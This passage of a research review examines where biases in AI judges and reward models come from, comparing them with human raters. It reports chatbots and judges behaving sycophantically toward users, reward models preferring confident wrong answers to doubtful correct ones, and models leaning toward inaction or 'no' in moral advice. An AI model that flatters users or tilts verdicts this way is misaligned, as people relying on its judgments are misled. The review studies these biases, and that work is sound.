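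In their experiments, reward gaps of this kind were common and shifted behavior in every setup they tried. These results concern how reward affects behavior, and they don't show that human raters produced the gaps.

Sharma and colleagues traced more of this process in a real system, Claude 2. As Anthropic trained it with a reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased, including the tendency to repeat a user's mistakes, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. But that tendency decreased when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from another model. The reward model had learned from human labels on helpfulness and AI labels on harmlessness, so its preferences weren't purely human. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before this stage of training began.

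Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made the before-and-after comparison that most research on judges lacks. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. These are the rates of sycophancy, averaged over the three models:

| Test | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% |
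| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Validates, hedges or accepts the framing | 47% | 78% | 79% |

The large increases in sycophancy came during or before instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. But in OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with the user's opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

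The preference labels leaned toward sycophancy, but training on them added little of it. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, and confirmed that shifting the activity along it generally raised or lowered the model's sycophancy. In all three models, preferred answers in the training pairs lay further toward the sycophantic end than rejected ones. The small effect of preference training may be partly because instruction tuning had used 7 to 43 times as many examples.

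The result doesn't rule out an indirect influence from human raters. Stronger models wrote many of the example answers used for instruction tuning, and those models had already been through preference training. A tendency to agree with users could have passed from raters to a commercial chatbot and then into the examples. Yang and colleagues couldn't check this because the chatbots' developers don't publish their training data. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

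A preference for agreement also doesn't have to start with people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values they had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention agreement, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then used a model judge with these instructions to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B. The copies agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to favor the opposite of each value. With randomly chosen values, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

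A model judge can be sycophantic toward the person who asks for the verdict. Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. The comments became more positive when the user claimed to like or have written the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. This form of sycophancy also increased during Claude 2's training with its reward model. This is the closest anyone has come to tracing the bias from human labels through a reward to a judge's verdict. But it doesn't show that the bias was inherited, because the researchers didn't compare Claude 2 with a version trained on labels without the preference for agreement. They also didn't ask people to review the same texts after hearing the same remarks, so there is no human baseline.

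Newer models side with the user less in at least one kind of judgment. Isley and colleagues had models decide who was at fault in the Reddit conflicts, first as told by the person asking and then as told by a neutral third party. A score of 0.5 means the change of narrator didn't shift the blame on average, and higher scores mean the model sided with the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

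When the researchers told two of these models to be more receptive, their verdicts shifted as well, from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The shift almost disappeared when the models wrote their answer before revising its tone. So a judge trained on ratings that reward only a kind tone might still learn to side with the user. Testing this would require training a model on pairs like Isley and colleagues', where both answers give the same verdict, and measuring the model's verdicts before and after.

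## Expressions of doubt and confidence

A correct answer can still begin with "I'm not sure, but". Such phrases are useful when a chatbot is likely to be wrong, because they prompt the user to check. If judges mark answers down for including them, training on their verdicts will make chatbots sound certain. Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* that model judges penalize doubt and people don't, which would mean that models did not inherit this bias from people. Newer models have since replaced all five judges they tested.

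### Adding a phrase to a finished answer

The EMBER benchmark has two parts. The first contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people had already marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers chose the 20 phrases of doubt ("I'm not sure") and the 20 of confidence ("I am certain") that chatbots use most. GPT-4o added one of these phrases to each answer, with instructions to change nothing else, and the researchers corrected about 2% of the results by hand. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and labelled that version correct or incorrect.

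In the second part, the judge had no reference and had to pick which of two answers to an instruction was correct. There are 823 pairs. Each answer could be plain, confident or doubtful, which gives nine combinations per pair, and the judge saw each combination in both orders.

Lee and colleagues report two measures:

accuracy change = accuracy with the phrase − accuracy without it

verdict switch rate = share of verdicts that went from right to wrong + share that went from wrong to right

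Adding doubt to GPT-4's correct answers turned 19.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts from right to wrong and 0.4% from wrong to right, so the switch rate was 19.8% and accuracy fell by 19.0 points. The two measures can differ widely. When both answers in a pair expressed doubt, Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its choices, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points because the changes nearly canceled out.

A judge that dislikes doubt will be less accurate on correct answers and more accurate on wrong ones, since it rejects more of both. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when doubt was added. The last column averages all 2,000 answers:

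| | GPT-4's correct answers | GPT-4's wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −47.2 | +40.4 | −26 |
| GPT-4o | −19.0 | +6.5 | −10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −5.2 | +4.5 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | −3.2 | +2.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | −3.0 | +8.3 | −1.1 |

The paper's main results show GPT-4-turbo gaining 2.0 points on correct answers, and Lee and colleagues describe it as an exception that favored expressions of doubt, but they seem to have swapped two columns. Their separate results for the two sets of questions average to a loss of 3.2 points on correct answers and a gain of 2.0 on wrong ones, so GPT-4-turbo was biased against expressions of doubt like the other judges. Confident phrases did less harm, with losses of 0.3 to 4.9 points across the five judges on GPT-4's correct answers.

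Some of the phrases arguably change the answer. "Seems unlikely" made up 6.7% of the doubtful phrases and "I don't know" another 4.4%. A judge has some reason to reject "it seems unlikely that Paris is the capital". Such phrases could account for a loss of three points, but not for one of 19 or 47.

### How people graded the same answers

For the human baseline, nine people recruited through a university's online community graded answers to 100 of the questions. Three saw the answers with confident phrases, three saw them plain, and three saw them with expressions of doubt. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively.

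These figures combine correct and wrong answers, so they should be compared with the last column of the table. People lost 0.3 points when doubt was added, far less than Llama-3-8B or GPT-4o. But each version received only 300 human verdicts, so the margin of error for the difference is roughly five points either way. The experiment can't show that the other three judges were more biased than people, because they lost only between 1 and 2.5 points.

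The most striking result in the paper has no human baseline. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after doubt was added to GPT-4o's answers. The same judge had lost only 3.0 points when it checked GPT-4's correct answers against a reference, but it lost 16.5 points when it had to choose between a correct answer with added doubt and a wrong answer without it. Having no reference, or having a rival answer to compare, seems to have made this judge much more sensitive to doubt. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern as a judge, losing only 5.0 points in the pairs.

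Asking Llama-3-70B to reason before its verdict reduced its loss in the pairs from 16.5 points to 7.7, but increased its loss on GPT-4's correct answers from 3.0 to 13.6.

### Doubt in preference data

The EMBER raters had the reference answer and only had to check whether the chatbot's answer matched it. Raters who produce preference data usually have no reference and choose the answer they think is better.

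Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases of doubt and confidence. OpenAssistant had trained a reward model on all four, which included Anthropic's HH-RLHF and two datasets from OpenAI. Phrases of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. When one text in a pair expressed doubt and the other was plain, raters chose the doubtful one 9% less often, which means they chose it in about 46% to 48% of such pairs, depending on how the 9% is read.

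Raters didn't favor confident phrases either. These phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%). Plain text beat confident text and doubtful text by about the same margin, and confident text beat doubtful text by a similar margin in direct comparisons.

The preference against doubt is small, and it may not be a bias. Zhou and colleagues didn't adjust for whether the texts were correct, and chatbots may express doubt more often when they are wrong. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of its labels may not be human choices. In the votes that Wedgwood and colleagues studied, people slightly favored answers that emphasized uncertainty, though that feature concerns what an answer discusses rather than phrases like "I'm not sure".

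### Why the reference answer matters

Another part of Zhou and colleagues' study shows how much a phrase can reveal to someone who doesn't know the answer. They gave nine chatbots multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express their certainty. Answers with confident phrases were right 53% of the time, and answers with doubtful phrases were right 32% of the time. Suppose a rater knows nothing about the subject and compares one answer of each kind. If exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent, the chance that it is the confident one is:

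(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.47 × 0.32) = 71%

A rater who has no reference answer makes sensible use of the evidence by picking the confident answer. A rater who has one can ignore expressions of doubt or confidence, because they add no information. People who show no bias when checking answers against a reference may therefore still prefer confident answers when they have none.

A reward model trained on the second kind of choice could learn to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In ordinary data, that would often be right. EMBER, however, adds doubt to correct and wrong answers alike, so the doubt is no longer evidence about accuracy and the learned penalty becomes a bias.

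Doubt also makes an answer less useful, even if it is right. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw questions about the capitals of obscure countries and the opening words of a chatbot's reply. They had to decide whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on 89% of confident openings, 86% of plain ones and only 10% of doubtful ones. A person who has to look up the capital anyway gains little from the reply and could reasonably prefer one that sounds sure.

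People can also be swayed when they are asked about correctness, if they don't have the answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had chatbots write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked the factual errors. They had no reference answer, although their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves:

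| | Crowdworkers found errors | Researchers found errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious texts | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative texts | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. This is a more serious mistake than using doubt as a clue, because the cautious texts were more accurate. The researchers' figures are rough because they come from at most about 60 texts per row, and the researchers knew what the study was testing. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, so these aren't counterfactual pairs.

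A separate group of crowdworkers rated the texts' overall quality, and more assertive texts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise the quality ratings, or good texts may sound more assertive.

How human raters respond to expressions of doubt depends on whether they can tell which answer is right and whether they are grading correctness or stating a preference. EMBER's raters are the right comparison for a judge that has a reference answer. But their ratings don't show that raters without one would have ignored the same phrases, so they don't rule out a human source for the bias.

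### From the labels to the scores

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model trained on the four datasets. They had it score typical openings of answers to questions about capitals. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and doubtful openings means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. The raters' choices in the training data would justify a gap of only about 0.1 to 0.2.

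This looks like amplification in the scores themselves, beyond the amplification caused by a judge always giving its likelier verdict. But the test replies were fragments such as "I think it's" that named no capital, and the reward model may score complete answers differently. In the training data, a phrase of doubt could also be a minor detail in a long text.

The order of the scores is more suggestive of inheritance. The raters' choices, the reward model and most of the EMBER judges all rank plain text first, confident text second and doubtful text last. We would expect this order if the judges had learned the preference from labels like the raters', but also if they penalized any added phrase and penalized doubt for a separate reason.

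Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training to find out when the preference arises. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the pretrained and instruction-tuned models expressed doubt more often than confidence, while the model trained with RLHF expressed confidence more often. Meta's Llama 2 models changed in the same direction between the pretrained and chat versions, although the chat versions had both instruction tuning and RLHF. Zhou and colleagues conclude that RLHF is a key cause of overconfidence. The comparison supports this for what models write, but it didn't test how they judge. Raters' labels also can't fully explain the change, because the labels slightly disfavored confident phrases too.

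The penalty persists in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant model again, along with four others that were close to the state of the art in 2026. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers didn't show these pairs to people.

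The researchers removed much of the bias without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activity over the doubtful versions and over the direct ones, took the difference as the direction that represents doubt, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. Each reward model then scored direct answers higher on questions where it had originally ranked the correct answer first, and doubtful answers higher where it hadn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, stayed at 70.1%. The reward models therefore had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general bias against doubt had hidden it. The experiment doesn't show where that bias came from.

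A judge's preference for confident answers may also come from another model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores to the end of answers and found that reward models favored answers with high confidence scores. One of the models they tested was ArmoRM, which chose most of the winners in the original Skywork collection. A reward model trained on labels from a model like this could learn to favor confidence even if no human rater did.

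### When two correct answers compete

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026), Datta and Baitalik repeated the EMBER test with one judge, the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini. They wrote confident and doubtful answers to 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The judge always had the reference answer.

In a pilot with 80 items, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of correct answers phrased confidently but only 60% of those phrased with doubt. Part of the gap came from unnatural Hindi sentences that the judge could have misread. After the researchers rewrote the templates and expanded the test, it accepted 99.84% of the confident answers and 99.92% of the doubtful ones. Like EMBER's human raters, GPT-4o-mini therefore showed no bias against doubt when it graded one answer at a time.

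When the judge compared two correct answers, it chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called the other four ties, although the prompt asked which answer was more correct. As with the markdown pairs, a slight but consistent preference could produce a result this lopsided. When the doubtful answer was correct and the confident one was wrong, the judge chose the doubtful answer in 1,277 of 1,280 pairs.

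## Question wording in surveys and moral dilemmas

The wording of a question can sway a judge's verdict, as can features of the text it reads, such as length, flattery and doubt. Asking whether an action is right should give the same result as asking whether it is wrong, with "yes" and "no" swapped, but often it doesn't. Survey researchers and moral psychologists have measured such effects in people for decades, so many of them already have a human baseline. In most of the studies below, models answer a survey question or decide what someone should do, rather than grade a text.

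### Survey questions with and without typos

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on original and altered versions of survey questions. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it compared models before and after tuning on human feedback.

Survey researchers already knew that five of the alterations shift people's answers: turning a choice into a statement to agree with, reversing the options, replacing "allow" with "forbid", adding a "don't know" option, and removing the middle option from a scale. Other alterations, such as typos and swapped letters, leave people's answers much the same. If a model has inherited human biases, its answers should shift with the first group of alterations but not the second.

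Most of the models didn't follow this pattern. Even when a model's answers shifted the way people's do, they also shifted in response to typos, so the resemblance may have been accidental.

The tuned models showed weaker human-like effects than the base models and reacted more strongly to changes that people ignore. When such a change affected both versions of a model, the effect was on average 81% larger in the tuned version.

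These results suggest that the human-like effects entered during pretraining and that tuning weakened them. If the models had learned these habits from raters' labels, we would expect tuning to strengthen them. The sensitivity to typos grew during tuning, but the models can hardly have copied it from raters, since people don't share it. It looks more like a side effect of the training. The comparison can't show which part of tuning was responsible, because Llama 2's chat versions learned from both example answers and preference labels.

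Tjuatja and colleagues took the human effects from earlier research and checked whether the models' answers moved in the same direction. They didn't compare effect sizes for people and models on the same questions, so their results can't show that a model amplified a human effect.

### Agreeing with whatever the question proposes

One of the five effects is *acquiescence bias*, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in people. Braun also objects that a "yes" can be ambiguous in the test used by Tjuatja and colleagues, which turned a choice between "sharer of news" and "receiver of news" into a negative question beginning "wouldn't you say you are".

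Braun used plainer wordings on nine tasks involving legal texts, in English, German and Polish. For example, a model might be asked whether a contract clause is valid or void, whether it agrees that the clause is valid, or whether it disagrees. Braun concludes that in English, models lean towards answering "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

Braun's own counts don't support this conclusion. Someone who answers consistently will say "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so the two rates of "yes" should average 50%. These are the rates for the 3,394 English items:

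| | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral question. But "no" to "Do you disagree?" means the *first* option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, so if it were consistent, it would have said "no" to the "disagree" version the same number of times. It said "no" only 1,390 times.

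The models chose the first option less often when the wording changed to a plain yes-or-no question. This could reflect a lean towards "no", but position bias may have raised the option's share in the neutral version, which always listed it first.

An average of 60% to 65% looks broadly similar to the human effect, but this is only suggestive. No people answered Braun's legal questions, and some models may have misread the "disagree" version.

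Acquiescence could also have different causes in people and models. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova describe two explanations for why people acquiesce. They may feel social pressure to agree with whoever is asking, or they may repeat the answer they have heard most often. A model could learn to repeat the most common answer directly from its pretraining text.

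### Doing nothing and saying no

Unlike the survey studies, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports answers from people and models to the same questions. It compares GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with three human samples of 285, 474 and 491 participants, the first of which was representative of the United States population.

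The first study used 22 dilemmas. Thirteen, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, involved a conflict between the greater good and a moral rule. The other nine were collective action problems, such as saving water in a drought, where self-interest conflicted with the group's interests. A second study reworded dilemmas into logically equivalent versions, and a third used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

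The researchers were looking for two biases. *Omission bias* is a preference for inaction, or for harm that comes from doing nothing over equal harm that comes from acting. *Yes–no bias* is a preference for one of the two words, whatever it means. Separating them requires changing both what happens by default and what "yes" means. An example in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* involves a roommate who needs help when you have a meeting. It can be extended to four questions:

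| Where you are now | Question | Someone who always stays put | Someone who always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the meeting | Do you leave to help? | No | No |
| In the meeting | Do you stay in the meeting? | Yes | No |
| With your roommate | Do you leave for the meeting? | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | No |

The first and third questions can't distinguish the two biases, because both lead to "no". The second and fourth can.

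Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the models, and the human results differed by type of problem:

| Effect | People | Models | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction in moral dilemmas | Preferred it | Preferred it more strongly | Amplified |
| Inaction in collective action problems | Altruistic about half the time, whether or not that meant acting | Altruistic about half the time when that meant acting, 99.25% when it didn't | Only in models |
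| Inaction in everyday conflicts | No such bias | Strong preference | Only in models |
| Saying "no" | Average gap of 4.6 points between "yes" and "no" | Gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points | Only in models |

The figures for saying "no" come from the everyday conflicts, according to 404 Media. This bias doesn't seem to be an amplified human one, even though people showed a gap of 4.6 points. Cheung and colleagues describe the models' tendency to say "no" as one that hasn't been found in people, and the acquiescence research suggests that people lean towards "yes". At least one model, GPT-4o, didn't lean towards "no", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

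In the collective action problems, models and people both chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but this match is probably a coincidence. A model with strong and equal biases towards altruism and inaction would choose altruism about half the time when the two conflict and almost always when they agree, as these models did.

Models tend to give their more likely verdict every time, which might explain part of the amplification in the moral dilemmas. This explains the everyday conflicts less well, because people showed no overall preference for inaction in those conflicts that models could have copied.

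### Did chatbot training cause these biases?

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, the ordinary chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good behavior. The paper's significance statement, reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2025), uses the more cautious phrase "some evidence".

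The comparison does count against pretraining as the source. People wrote the pretraining text and people have omission bias, but the pretrained model showed no strong preference for inaction. Centaur shows that further training alone doesn't produce the biases. The kind of human data may be what matters. Centaur learned from people's choices, whereas preference labels record which answers people like. A rater who would personally leave the meeting might still prefer a chatbot that gives cautious advice, and a model trained on that rater's labels could then learn a preference for inaction that the rater doesn't have.

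This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Chatbot training also includes example answers and training to refuse harmful requests, and either could teach a model to say "no" or recommend doing nothing. Yang and colleagues separated the effect of each training stage on sycophancy and found that most of the increase occurred before preference training. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for omission bias in Llama 3.1.

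The pretrained model might also have had the same biases but expressed them weakly. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses a formula that shows how this could happen:

P(choosing an action) = sigmoid((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is how much the model favors the action, and m is the push from the wording, which is positive in one version of the question and negative in the other. The parameter s measures how gradually the answer changes as θ changes, so a decisive model has a small s. Suppose a model has no preference between two actions (θ = 0) and the wording pushes it by 0.1. If s is 1, it chooses the action 52% of the time with one wording and 48% with the other. If s is 0.1, the rates are 73% and 27%.

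Chatbot training could therefore make a bias visible just by making the model more decisive, without changing the push from the wording. Estimating m separately for the pretrained and chatbot versions would show whether it does. Greater decisiveness is a less convincing explanation for the survey results. Tjuatja and colleagues altered the same questions in both ways, so greater decisiveness should have strengthened or weakened both kinds of effect together, but one grew and the other shrank.

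### A larger test of omission bias

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier study by Cheung and colleagues measured omission bias with only 13 paired vignettes, which mostly set the greater good against moral rules. They add that the vignettes came from research on people, with no reproducible procedure for choosing those likely to reveal the bias, and that the models came from only a few families.

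Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 218 paired scenarios. In one, the agent has hit a deer with a car, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone with a consistent preference about whether the deer should die would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias.

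They evaluated eight models in the main test and five more in an appendix. These are some of the results:

| | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
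| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

As with answer order, random variation in answers would produce both kinds of inconsistency about equally often, so the difference between the first two columns is more informative than the first column alone. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly leaned towards inaction, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o leaned little either way, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. Lee and colleagues compared two model sizes in each of three families, and the larger model always answered "no" to both less often. Llama's rate fell from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11.0% with 70 billion.

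The rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each scenario as each of five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept only scenarios where at least two of these roles consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models in the main test said "no" to both versions 30% of the time on the selected scenarios, but 17% on a random sample from the full pool of 657.

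A more serious problem is that "no" always means inaction in this benchmark. The benchmark uses only the equivalents of the first and third questions in the roommate example, so it can't separate omission bias from a preference for the word "no". It extends the evidence of models' inconsistency to more dilemmas and model families, but it has no human participants, so the evidence for amplification still comes from Cheung and colleagues' data.

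Asking the eight models to reason step by step before answering cut the average rate of "no" to both from 30.0% to 14.0%. But "yes" to both rose from 6.2% to 14.3%, so the models lost their overall preference for inaction but became only somewhat more consistent. Having them give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate of "no" to both to 40.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has recommended inaction, its later reasoning may rationalize that choice.

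### The word, its position and the verdict

Huang examined the preference for "no" more closely in ten models released by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas based on Cheung and colleagues' materials. The bias could come from the verdict that "no" expresses, the word itself or its position, since either "yes" or "no" has to come first.

Huang asked each question with "approve" and with "oppose", and printed the words in both orders. On a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, which means it said "no" about 95% of the time. This score can be divided into two parts:

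−0.91 = −0.70 (the word "no") − 0.21 (the second position)

With reasoning turned on, the score moved 0.70 closer to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Lee and colleagues' benchmark may therefore partly reflect a preference for the word "no", though that benchmark used different questions.

To separate a model's verdict from any preference for the word "yes" or "no", Huang had models answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, then swapped the letters and the order. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had hardly any preference for either word. But it scored +0.42 for affirming whatever the question proposed, so it tended to approve when asked about approval and oppose when asked about opposition. This resembles human acquiescence. When Huang replaced the approve–oppose pair with two fully rewritten questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, however, the score fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which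 could be chance. The original result may therefore depend on the verbs "approve" and "oppose".

The newer models differed in their biases. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes", and Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting showed only small effects of any kind. This variation makes it less likely that the preference for particular words has a common human source, although differences in labels and training methods could also explain the variation. Huang didn't test the crossed versions on people, so there is no human baseline for the separate parts.

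Huang also asked models to describe their decision in their own words and had other models classify the answers. The answers committed to one course of action 97.5% of the time. When two classifiers from different model families both found a commitment, they never assigned the answer to opposite courses. A developer who needs yes-or-no verdicts could likewise have the judge explain its decision first and then convert the explanation into a label.

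### Who gets hurt

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, varying the victim's gender between versions of the question. The models answered each version 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Six models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman. The gap was large for GPT-5.5, which averaged 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman, and small for Claude Fable 5, which averaged 5.06 and 4.79. Mistral Small 4 showed a clear gap only for torture. Of the other three models, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always strongly disagreed, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always strongly agreed. These three may still have a gender bias, but the scale can't show it when a model always picks an endpoint.

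The averages also cover very few dilemmas. Repeating a question 50 times shows how consistently a model answers that question, but not whether it would treat men and women differently in another dilemma.

Bolzoni and Capraro didn't survey people, but they cite human studies of gender in moral dilemmas. One varied the victim's gender in a version of the trolley problem where someone pushes a person off a footbridge, and found that participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. Another varied the decision-maker's gender and found that it didn't affect how people evaluated the decision. These results are compatible, and the first study more closely matches the models' task.

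Most of the models that showed a gender bias therefore leaned in a direction also found in people. Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that the models may be amplifying an intuition already in their training data, but say that their results can't confirm this. In an earlier study of GPT models, Fulgu and Capraro found a related gender bias in guesses about who wrote a phrase, and attributed it to fine-tuning instead. Without human answers to the same questions, we can't say whether GPT-5.5's gap of five points is larger than people's.

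### Human and model judgments of the same harm

*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) collected answers to the same 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Some scenarios were impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, and others were personal, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. People and both models judged the impersonal sacrifices more acceptable.

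The effect is 2.23 and 12.11 in the models and 0.69 in people, but these figures don't establish that the models amplify the human effect. Each figure is a difference divided by the spread of the answers, and repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from 30 different people. If the acceptance rate differed by 20 points between the two kinds of scenario in both people and models, a spread of 29 points would give an effect of 0.69, and a spread of 1.65 points would give 12.11. A later version of the paper, *A moral Turing test*, describes the models as replicating the human effect. Whether the effect is a bias is debatable, since pushing someone is a different act from diverting a vehicle.

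*Road rage against the machine* makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the harm identical and varying whether a driverless car or a human driver caused it. Earlier research had found that people blame machines more than humans for the same harm, and the paper reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share this bias. This is consistent with the models inheriting the bias from human writing, but it doesn't show at which stage of training they acquired it.

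Few studies seem to have asked both people and models to rate the harm or ethics of the same texts while changing only a surface cue, such as formatting or tone. Isley and colleagues changed the tone of advice but kept its conclusion fixed, and their participants rated the advice rather than the ethics of what it recommended. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) relabeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They found that the models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to this change, and concluded that earlier findings about how closely models' moral preferences match people's can't be upheld.

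## Labels saying that a text was written by a person or by AI

Researchers can change an authorship label without changing the text, so any shift in the verdict must come from the label. Length and tone are harder to isolate. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) gave people and models the same texts with the same labels. Both groups favored whichever text was labeled as human-written, and the models' bias was about 2.5 times as large as people's.

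### Queneau's styles with the labels swapped

The human-written texts come from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story 99 times. A man quarrels with another passenger on a bus, and two hours later a friend advises him to add a button to his overcoat. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a version in Cockney dialect and a lipogram, which avoids the letter "e". GPT-4 then rewrote Queneau's plainest version in each of the 30 styles, following short instructions such as "Rewrite the story as a haiku."

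The judges read a description of the style and both versions, then chose the version that matched the style better. The versions had no labels in the first condition, true labels in the second ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and swapped labels in the third. Each of the 556 human participants judged five styles in only one condition. Thirteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, judged every pair three times in each condition.

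bias = share choosing the AI text under swapped labels − share choosing it under true labels

The first two rows of the table give the main results. The others come from follow-up experiments on models only:

| | No label | True labels | Swapped labels | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| Models, neutral labels | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
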